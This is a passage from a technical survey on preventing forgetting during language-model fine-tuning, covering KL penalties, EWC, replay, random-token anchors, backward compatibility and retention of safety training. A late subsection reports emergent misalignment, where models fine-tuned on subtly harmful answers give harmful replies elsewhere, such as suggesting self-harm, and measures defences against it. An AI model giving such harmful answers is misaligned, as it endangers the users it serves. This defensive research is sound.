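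The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before the fine-tuning. The penalty is most common in reinforcement learning (RL), where the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts and training makes the answers that earn a high reward more likely. For a prompt $x$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

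where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The right answer's probability is therefore 0.40 at $\beta = 1$, 0.65 at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$. As in distillation, the penalty pulls the model towards the old answers whether or not they are correct, so any improvement must come from the reward.

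The standard penalty covers only the prompts used in training. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, relate this penalty to the Fisher information $F$ on those prompts. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$. EWC's penalty has the same form, but EWC computes $F$ on the old task's data. In the two-weight model, where task A has the input (1, 1) and task B has (1, 0), a penalty on B's input is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1^2$. It does not constrain the second weight, although A's answer depends on that weight.

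A KL penalty may fail to protect an old ability because of what it measures, what it pulls the model towards, or which inputs the trainer applies it to.

### A stronger penalty or some of the old text

OpenAI ran into this problem when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and used RL to raise the reward on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They included a KL penalty to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The resulting model still scored below GPT-3 on several public tests.

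They tried two remedies on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The first was to raise $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its default. The reward dropped significantly, and performance "never fully recovers on DROP and SQuAD", two tests of answering questions about a passage. The second was to mix pretraining text into the RL training by adding the term

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big],$$

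which rewards the model for predicting that text. With $\gamma$ at 20 or more, the losses on both tests disappeared, at only a small cost in reward.

They chose $\gamma = 27.8$ for every model size. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a description. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved cases.

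| Score | GPT-3 | RL with KL penalty | RL with KL penalty and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

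The pretraining text raised every score, and on HellaSwag the final model surpassed GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that it still lagged on SQuADv2, but their figures show a gap only when the prompt contained no examples. The largest remaining gap was on DROP without examples, where the model regained just 2 of the 14 points it had lost. The protection also weakened slightly as training continued. In a run twice as long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended a little below.

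Ouyang and colleagues got similarly poor results from the KL penalty whether the reference model was the supervised fine-tuned model or the original GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning had by itself lowered several of these scores, so even a perfect match with the fine-tuned model might not have brought them back. Using GPT-3, which predates that loss, could in principle have restored part of it, but the model still did not fully recover.

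That suggests the inputs made the difference, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining text was critical. But their comparison changes both the text and the training targets. The KL penalty keeps the model close to an old model's predictions on customers' prompts, while the added term trains it to predict the true next tokens in pretraining text. Either change, or both, could explain the better result.

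### Staying close without a penalty

More recent work suggests that RL often needs little help to preserve old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the open model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They compared RL without a KL term to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce supplied answers. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, RL had left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered them considerably. The difference was largest for maths.

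Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the original model because it learns from the model's own answers. In their small test of this, a network must name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that when shown a 4, the network starts with a probability of 0.4 on "4", 0.2 on "8" and 0.4 on odd digits. Moving all the probability onto the even digits in their existing proportions puts two thirds on "4" and one third on "8", a divergence of 0.51 from the start. Training on supervised labels that are always "8" leads to answers that are just as correct, but the divergence is 1.61.

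Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. The best predictor was the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the usual penalty, averaged over the original model's answers. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small test and 71% in the language models. The change in the weights, scaled by their Fisher information as in EWC, explained only 58% in the small test. The researchers also found that supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions caused even less forgetting than RL, so staying close mattered more in that test than using RL.

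Limiting the divergence on the training prompts with a KL penalty won't necessarily reduce forgetting, although this result seems to favour doing so. The language models in this study had no penalty, so a small divergence on the training prompts may have been a sign that training had changed the model little on other prompts too. A penalty can keep the divergence small on the training prompts while the model continues to change on others, which may be what happened with InstructGPT.

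To test the penalty's contribution, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game in *Retaining by Doing*. RL gave similar gains on the new task and similar losses elsewhere with the penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) and without it ($\beta = 0$), except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

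The table shows the larger models' results, with the penalty turned on for RL. All figures are changes in points, and those for the other tasks are averages.

| Model and new task | Supervised, new task | Supervised, other tasks | RL, new task | RL, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
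| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic game | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic game | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

RL mostly preserved the old scores, and the few increases were too small to count as improvements. Chen and colleagues attribute this retention to training on fresh data from the model itself. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

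Two bell curves illustrate the mechanism, one representing old knowledge and the other the new skill. If the model can represent both, RL can move the second curve to its new target without changing the first, while supervised training also takes probability away from the first. But RL forgot slightly more than supervised training when the model had only one curve, and it began to forget even with two when the new target was far away.

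The two studies disagree about whether divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across all their models and tasks. Pooling the tasks makes this a harsh test, because the scale of the divergence varies between them. For Llama 3.2 1B, supervised training on the model's own answers gave a divergence of 39 on general knowledge and 797 on the arithmetic game, yet the model forgot more after the general knowledge training. Reversals within a single task are better evidence against divergence as a predictor. On general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 after training on its own answers and 9.2 after training on another model's, but it lost 14.0 points after training on its own answers and 11.9 after training on the other model's.

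### The same penalty in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning lacks RL's tendency to keep a model close to its starting point, so a KL penalty has more drift to prevent. Riemer and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, with only 1,000 training examples each. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones, here less than 0.5% of the model's size.

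Even this light training lowered the largest model's average score on six general benchmarks by 20.9 points, from 68.3 to 47.4. That is below the 48.1 that the smallest model scored before any fine-tuning.

Riemer and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the new task's inputs, as in the standard form. They also tried training on general web text as a substitute for the unpublished pretraining data, with one passage for each new example. The next table averages the results over the four model sizes. The new-task gain is in points on a measure of how closely the output resembles a reference answer.

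| Defence | Points lost on general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.001$ | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Web text and KL penalty, $\beta = 0.001$ | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Web text and KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | −0.1 | 1.5 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the model forgot nothing but learned little. The weakest penalty is more impressive, because it nearly halved the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty prevented 92% of the loss in old scores and kept about 70% of the gain on the new task. The 0.1-point rise in the last row is negligible, although the 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points with the same combination.

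The penalty on new inputs preserved old scores better than text resembling the pretraining data did, the reverse of the InstructGPT result, possibly because the two kinds of training damage a model differently. Training on a thousand headlines is unlikely to erase much knowledge, so a good part of the 15-point loss may be a general change in how the model responds, of a kind that brief retraining can undo. Such a change would show up on almost any prompt, so a penalty on the new task's prompts could prevent it. The InstructGPT training was much longer and optimized a learned reward, and it may have changed abilities that its prompts seldom exercised. Neither study tested this explanation.

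The web text had its own disadvantage, because training on it taught the models to predict a new collection of text rather than to keep their old predictions.

### Old predictions on text the model writes itself

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, separated the form of the term from its inputs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The added term used one of two sets of inputs:

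- Substitute text from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open model.
- Text that Llama wrote itself. They gave it only the marker that opens a document, and it produced material resembling pretraining data, such as the summary of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

On each set, they compared a KL penalty towards the original model's predictions with ordinary next-token training, as in InstructGPT's added term.

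The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either set of inputs, but next-token training on the substitute text made forgetting worse than with no defence. Since both methods were tested on the same substitute text, the difference must come from the training objective. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training forces the model to learn the substitute text's own patterns, while the KL penalty only trains it to predict as before. In Riemer and colleagues' tests, next-token training on substitute text did reduce forgetting, so the harm isn't inevitable. It may depend on how well the text matches the original data and on how much damage fine-tuning would otherwise do.

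On text that the original model wrote, next-token training and a KL penalty toward that model have the same gradient on average. If the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "dog" 0.4, a large sample of its continuations will contain the two words in about those proportions. But each continuation has only one of them, so next-token training has a noisier gradient than the KL penalty, which uses both probabilities at every step.

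In another experiment, they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. A KL penalty on the real pretraining data gave the least forgetting, while LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and still forgot more. Applying the penalty to text the model had generated also worked, so the inputs need not be the original ones, provided that they cover similar material. This method is distillation on substitutes for the old data. Li and Hoiem had suggested using such substitutes for images but did not have any.

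Even with good inputs, a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of 6 million parameters on mostly English text with some Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Lack of capacity can therefore explain forgetting in small models with very long pretraining, although it does not explain forgetting in the standard image tests. Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, so it is uncertain how soon larger models reach this limit.

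### Anchors made of random tokens

The inputs can also be random tokens, which are even easier to obtain. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the original model sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary and stores a summary of the model's predictions. During fine-tuning, it penalizes departures from those predictions. CFA stands for content-free anchoring, since the inputs contain nothing about the abilities the method should protect.

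They tested it on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle images and text, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used RL to train each model on navigation, questions from medical books or visual puzzles, and measured forgetting on ten other benchmarks. RL did not reliably preserve old abilities. In one navigation run without a KL penalty, accuracy at counting objects fell from 82.5% to 49.1%, but gains in maths and reasoning offset the drop, so the average change across the benchmarks was a gain of 0.4%. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mainly report averages, which could hide similar losses. However, Kumar and colleagues also found much less forgetting when they applied RL to four text-only models.

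They therefore report the benchmark that fell most in each run. With random anchors, that benchmark lost between 0.1% and 9.1% of its original score across all nine combinations of model size and training task. The loss reached 36.0% with a KL penalty on the training prompts and 94.1% with EWC.

The method differs from a KL penalty in form as well as inputs. At each position it compares the average token vector that the two models predict,

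$$\Big\|\sum_v \pi(v)\,e_v-\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,e_v\Big\|^2,$$

where $e_v$ is the list of numbers that represents token $v$ inside the model. Moving probability from "big" to "large" costs little, because their vectors are similar, while KL treats them as unrelated. Positions where the original model hesitates between a few tokens count for more.

Further tests on navigation with the 2-billion-parameter model show that both differences matter. On real images and questions, the new measure retained more earlier performance than KL with the same weighting, and weighted KL retained more than ordinary KL. The order was mostly the same on random tokens. When the measure was kept the same, 320 real inputs protected earlier performance better than 320 random ones. Real and random inputs did equally well at 640, and above that the worst loss was smaller with random inputs.

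Anchoring a model on real inputs mainly preserves the abilities those inputs cover. On six extra benchmarks, the model with real anchors kept its ability to read text in pictures, which its anchors included, but lost accuracy on questions about diagrams, which were missing from them. Its largest loss was 29.9%, compared with 7.4% for the model anchored on random tokens.

Kumar and colleagues explain this with a transfer coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the effect on an old ability to the effect on the anchors, over all directions in which training moves the weights. In the two-weight model, changing the second weight has no effect on the output at B's input (1, 0), so with an anchor there the coefficient for task A is infinite. Suppose instead that the anchors are random inputs whose two numbers are independent, with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. If the weights change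 by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the average squared change in output on the anchors is $\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$. The squared change in A's output is $(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2$, which can be up to twice as large, so the coefficient is 2.

In the same example, random anchors give the same penalty as diagonal EWC, so training on B again misses the joint solution. Training with an anchor at A's own input would reach it. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that random anchors can prevent side effects on unrelated abilities, but protecting an ability closely tied to the new task requires relevant inputs.

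The table shows some of the accuracies behind the navigation results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The KL run used a slightly different RL algorithm from the other three.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | RL, no penalty | RL, KL on training prompts | New measure, real inputs | New measure, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 82.5 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 79.6 |
| Reading documents | 68.6 | 67.4 | 45.8 | 70.9 | 67.5 |
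| Reasoning about charts | 28.0 | 20.2 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 28.1 |
| Maths with diagrams | 37.4 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| General visual questions | 46.7 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Navigation (new task) | 3.5 | 78.7 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 87.0 |

Random anchors kept the first three abilities within about 3 points of their original scores. On the next two, the model beat its original scores by 9 and 13 points, even though the penalty term pulled it towards its old predictions. Most of that improvement came from the RL training, since it also appeared without a penalty. All three penalties preserved almost all of the improvement, including the KL penalty, which did not preserve document reading.

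## Where keeping old behaviour is the goal

Improving performance on an old task matters little if it is already good enough. Mundt and colleagues, who argue against regularization, acknowledge that some tasks may meet their requirements from the start, in which case the trainer only needs the old behaviour to last. This is roughly the case when a company must delete its old data, a pretrained model needs only small changes, users rely on a model's existing answers, or safety training has to survive fine-tuning. A preservation term can help in all these cases, but it also preserves some things the trainer would rather change.

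### When the old data has to go

Some companies must delete user data within hours or days. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues compared defences against forgetting that work under such a rule. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, stored no images, and tested it without telling it which task each image came from. The network made a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so that training on new classes would not lower the scores of old ones.

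| Final accuracy (%) | Random starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Distillation | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| Distillation and EWC | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| Distillation and ridge penalty | 21.6 | 35.6 |

With random starting weights, adding a weight penalty to distillation made the final result worse. EWC reduced forgetting from 27.2 to 7.8 points when the tester named the task, but the network learned the later classes less well. With pretrained weights, both penalties improved final accuracy. Smith and colleagues explain that a pretrained network already has features that suit the new classes, so it can learn them with smaller changes.

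They say their results disprove the belief that weight penalties fail in this condition. That claim is too strong for the CIFAR-100 test, where EWC without distillation, starting from random weights, scored 7.7%, no better than the network with no protection against forgetting.

Their test on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, graffiti and other unusual pictures in 200 classes, gives the claim better support. They froze most of a pretrained network and trained only some of the weights in its attention layers. A ridge penalty reached 76.06%, about one point below joint training on all the data. EWC reached 64.66%, and training with the same output layer but no penalty reached 48.93%. Besides treating all weights equally, the ridge penalty had the advantage of holding the network near its pretrained state from the first task, whereas EWC had no importance estimates until that task was over. Testing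 a version of EWC with a ridge penalty during the first task would show how much of the 11-point gap comes from the late start.

Deleting the images does not delete what the network learned from them. Smith and colleagues avoid methods that reconstruct training images from a network's weights, partly because such images may also violate privacy. A preservation term may therefore satisfy a rule against storing data but still help keep a person's influence in the model when that person wants it removed.

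Privacy is also a reason for using EWC in statistics, according to Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*. In amortized Bayesian inference, a network learns from simulated data to estimate the posterior over a statistical model's parameters. Once trained, it handles each new dataset almost instantly. Its estimates can be poor on real data that differ from the simulations, so Mishra and colleagues continue training on real observations. They need no labels for this. By Bayes' rule, the ratio

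$$\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)}$$

has the same value for every parameter setting $\theta$. If the network's estimate replaces the true posterior in the denominator, any variation in the ratio reveals an error, and training reduces that variation.

In the first experiment, the network learned ten regression datasets in turn, nine of them real. Without protection against forgetting, its estimates ended up worse than before it had seen any real data. EWC prevented much of this damage, but its final results were only slightly better than those of the network trained on simulations alone. Replay did best, although it kept only one of the ten subsets of each dataset, or 100 observations. On air traffic figures from 15 countries, EWC did almost as well as replay. On reaction times from eight psychology experiments, even the unprotected network showed no marked forgetting, perhaps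 because the datasets were so similar, so there was little for a penalty to improve.

Replay has an advantage here because its loss is smallest at the exact posterior, so training on old observations can keep correcting old estimates. EWC pulls the network back to its earlier approximations, including their errors. Mishra and colleagues also recommend EWC for long sequences of tasks, because a replay buffer would keep growing. But their version of EWC stores a full set of weights and importances for every task, so its memory use also grows, almost certainly faster than a buffer of 100 observations per task. Huszár's proposal to use a single anchor would avoid this growth. Without that change, privacy is a better reason than memory to choose EWC over replay.

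### Adapting a pretrained model in small steps

For a large pretrained model, ordinary EWC stores the current weights, the old weights and an importance value for each weight, which together take about three times the memory of the model itself. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by combining EWC with LoRA, which writes the change to each frozen weight matrix as a product $AB$ of two much thinner matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, two thin matrices of width 10 contain 20,000 numbers in total instead of a million.

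The obvious combination is to give $A$ and $B$ separate EWC penalties, but the model's behaviour depends only on their product. Suppose that each is a single number. The pairs (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both change the weight by 1, yet the penalty $a^2+b^2$ is 2 for one and about 100 for the other. Their method, EWC-LoRA, penalizes the product instead:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2.$$

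The frozen weights are the anchor, so the method needs no second copy of them. After each task, it adds $AB$ to the frozen weights, adds the task's importances to a running total, and starts again with new thin matrices, so storage does not grow with the number of tasks. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 87.91% with this penalty and 86.41% with separate penalties.

The table compares EWC-LoRA with CL-LoRA, its strongest competitor, on four image datasets. DomainNet covers styles from photographs to sketches, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Neither method was given the task each image belonged to during testing.

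| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 82.99 | 69.79 | 64.87 | 40.01 |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91 | 73.46 | 72.86 | 59.89 |
| CL-LoRA | 87.65 | 71.06 | 78.72 | 57.62 |
| Joint training | 92.82 | 76.84 | 81.69 | 65.01 |

The penalty raised plain LoRA's score by about nine points on average. EWC-LoRA beat CL-LoRA on three of the four datasets but lost by almost six points on ImageNet-R, so CL-LoRA was slightly ahead on average.

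Even without a penalty, LoRA reached 83% on CIFAR-100, while a network with no defence against forgetting scored about 8% in van de Ven and colleagues' class-incremental test. Good pretrained features are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since EWC failed with such features in de Haan and colleagues' tests. How the output layer is trained probably matters too. In Smith and colleagues' ImageNet-R test, a different output layer raised the accuracy of fine-tuning with no defence against forgetting from 10% to 49%.

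Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the penalty reduced new learning. They compared accuracy just after each task with that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone, and they recorded how much of its best accuracy each task kept to the end. With the penalty, the share kept on CIFAR-100 rose from 87.6% to 94.5%, while new learning fell only from 98.9% to 98.0%. On ImageNet-R, the share kept rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, but new learning fell from 99.6% to 93.2%. They suggest that the unusual styles of ImageNet-R's pictures require larger changes to the model.

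Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 10 to 10 billion, and 10 million worked well on every dataset. When they replaced the empirical Fisher with exact Fisher information from 500 random images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, to 88.28%, and the best $\lambda$ was a hundred times smaller. The hundredfold drop fits the earlier calculation, in which a confident classifier's empirical importances were about a hundred times too small.

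EWC-LoRA needed about 24 GB of memory during training, compared with 18 GB for plain LoRA, and took almost no longer to train. However, its importance estimates become less accurate as more tasks are added. The estimates also come only from these tasks, so the penalty does not specifically protect the pretrained model's other abilities, which these tests did not measure.

A trainer can choose which behaviour the importances reflect. In *Act on What You See* (2026), a robot first learns to move considerately among people, then to slow down or stop before a collision. EWC protects the first skill during the second stage, using importances estimated only from scenes judged safe. These importances therefore give no direct weight to the robot's old behaviour in dangerous scenes, which the second stage has to change.

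### When users depend on existing answers

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still fail on questions that the old version answered correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls each such case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all test examples that are negative flips. Users may notice these failures more than a general improvement, for example when a voice assistant stops understanding a familiar command.

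Published language models show the same effect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from the update of Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. The problem asks for the weekly income of a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who pay $15 each. The old model correctly calculated $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which is the income from Saturday and a single weekday. Across five updates of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems in a programming test, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those.

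Training on all the old data does not prevent negative flips. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, trained a model to recognize 60 kinds of request to a voice assistant, first on 1,000 examples and then on those plus 500 more. The next table gives the results as percentages of the test set. The last column is calculated from the others, because the change in accuracy equals the errors corrected minus the correct answers lost.

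| Update method | Accuracy | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no update | 81.8 | – | – |
| Retrain from the pretrained model | 83.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Continue from the old model | 83.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Continue with ridge penalty | 83.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Continue with EWC | 83.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Continue with distillation | 83.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Average old and new weights | 83.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

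Compared with full retraining, EWC halved the number of correct answers lost, with almost the same accuracy, but it also corrected over a third fewer of the old model's errors. If two updates are equally accurate, the one that loses fewer correct answers must also fix fewer errors. The more compatible update is therefore better for users who have built habits around the old answers, but worse for those waiting for a particular mistake to be fixed.

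The last method in the table, which Schumann and colleagues propose, is simpler than a penalty. They train the new model without one and then set the weights to

$$\alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

EWC does a similar averaging at every training step. Averaging once at the end lets the trainer adjust $\alpha$ without retraining, whereas trying a new EWC strength requires a full run, which took nearly twice as long as ordinary training.

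Neither method helps reliably when the update adds a category. When a fourth topic was added to a news classifier, 4.3% of answers flipped from right to wrong with EWC, 4.2% without it, and 3.5% with full retraining. If the new topic overlaps with the old ones, the boundaries between them have to move, so keeping the old weights may not help.

Distillation can focus on the answers worth keeping. As Schumann and colleagues describe it, the version in *Positive-Congruent Training* gives more weight to examples that the old model got right. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) starts from a direct limit on negative flips in language tasks, then replaces it with a distillation term because that is easier to optimize. However, ordinary distillation also preserves the old model's incorrect answers, whereas the limit applies only to correct ones.

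For larger language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% on some tasks. The highest rates may partly reflect the scoring, because in summarization even a small drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. *MUSCLE* trains an adapter, a small added set of weights, to make the new model more compatible with the old one. This reduced the flips while mostly keeping the performance gains.

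Another option is to keep the old model and use it for questions the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested which signals could identify those questions. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while measures of how far the two models' predictions diverged helped more often on harder maths and code. No signal was best for every update. A large divergence is therefore an imperfect sign that the new model has lost a correct answer, which also limits how precisely a KL penalty can prevent such losses.

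*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) controls the loss of correct answers more directly. Its method lets a model decline questions it cannot answer and sets the threshold for declining by checking how many correct answers the model would lose on held-out examples.

### Keeping safety training through later fine-tuning

Companies that fine-tune language models on customers' data want the models to keep refusing harmful requests. Even harmless customer data can weaken those refusals, and a few harmful examples can do much more damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and fine-tuning on customer data as the second. It tests EWC, a version of LwF, several replay methods and a model-merging method on three language models and three customer tasks.

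All these methods reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. DER, the form of replay that uses the model's own stored outputs as targets, did best. Here it stores harmful prompts with the safe model's raw scores, which are the outputs the company wants to keep. The version of LwF that Alssum and colleagues tested compares the old and new models only on the customer's data, which may contain nothing that calls for a refusal. The company owns the safety data, so it has no privacy reason to avoid storing the prompts.

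In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one field starts to give harmful answers in others. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several ways to prevent this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields, and had another language model judge its answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field.

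One defence penalised KL divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning data, with a strength of 0.1. Another mixed in harmless examples equal to 5% of the data. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples whose answers the original model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted badly, and left out refusals. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful.

| Field | General questions, no defence | With KL penalty | With selected examples | Same field, no defence | With KL penalty | With selected examples |
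|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Law | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Medicine | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers to general questions in every field. At most 2.3% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 11% to 15% with the selected examples. But the penalty also held back the fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues use the same-field figures to measure whether a defence lets the model learn its training task, even when that task is giving bad medical advice, and the selected examples did much better on this measure. Each figure comes from a single run.

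A KL penalty interfered less with learning on a harmless task. When Kaczér and colleagues used RL to train a smaller model on school maths, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it. Mixing in harmless examples gave 91.3%. They also cite a finding that the penalty's protection is fragile, because misalignment can spread after only a little further training without it.

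A penalty on the model's activations (its intermediate results) barely reduced the misalignment. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining either weights or activations alone is not enough, and constrains both together.

Other methods use a narrower or weaker penalty to interfere less with learning the new task. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) limits the KL penalty to a set of safety-related tokens. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits each weight change into a part that affects safety and a part that serves the new task, and uses Fisher information to penalize the safety part. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) weakens the KL penalty as training proceeds. The goal is to keep a model from picking up unwanted traits from apparently unrelated training data while still letting it learn the task.

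### When the old behaviour has to change

Kaczér and colleagues built a test in which the model's old answers are wrong. The model had to simplify algebraic expressions, but in three of the four versions the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems. With the KL penalty, it solved none in two versions and 1% in the third, the same as before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the model solved 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

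Kaczér and colleagues conclude that the penalty blocks tasks that require very different behaviour. A calculation suggests that the penalty's nominal strength does not fully explain this. Suppose the original model gives a newly correct answer a probability of 0.001. If the loss is the usual loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence, the optimum still gives that answer a probability above 0.9, for either direction of the divergence. The penalty may have been stronger in practice, for instance if the code summed it over all tokens but averaged the main loss, or training may have stopped far from the optimum.

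Unlike the swapped operators, which required the model to abandon an ability, a new task can be unfamiliar without contradicting the old behaviour. The original model scored zero on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it.

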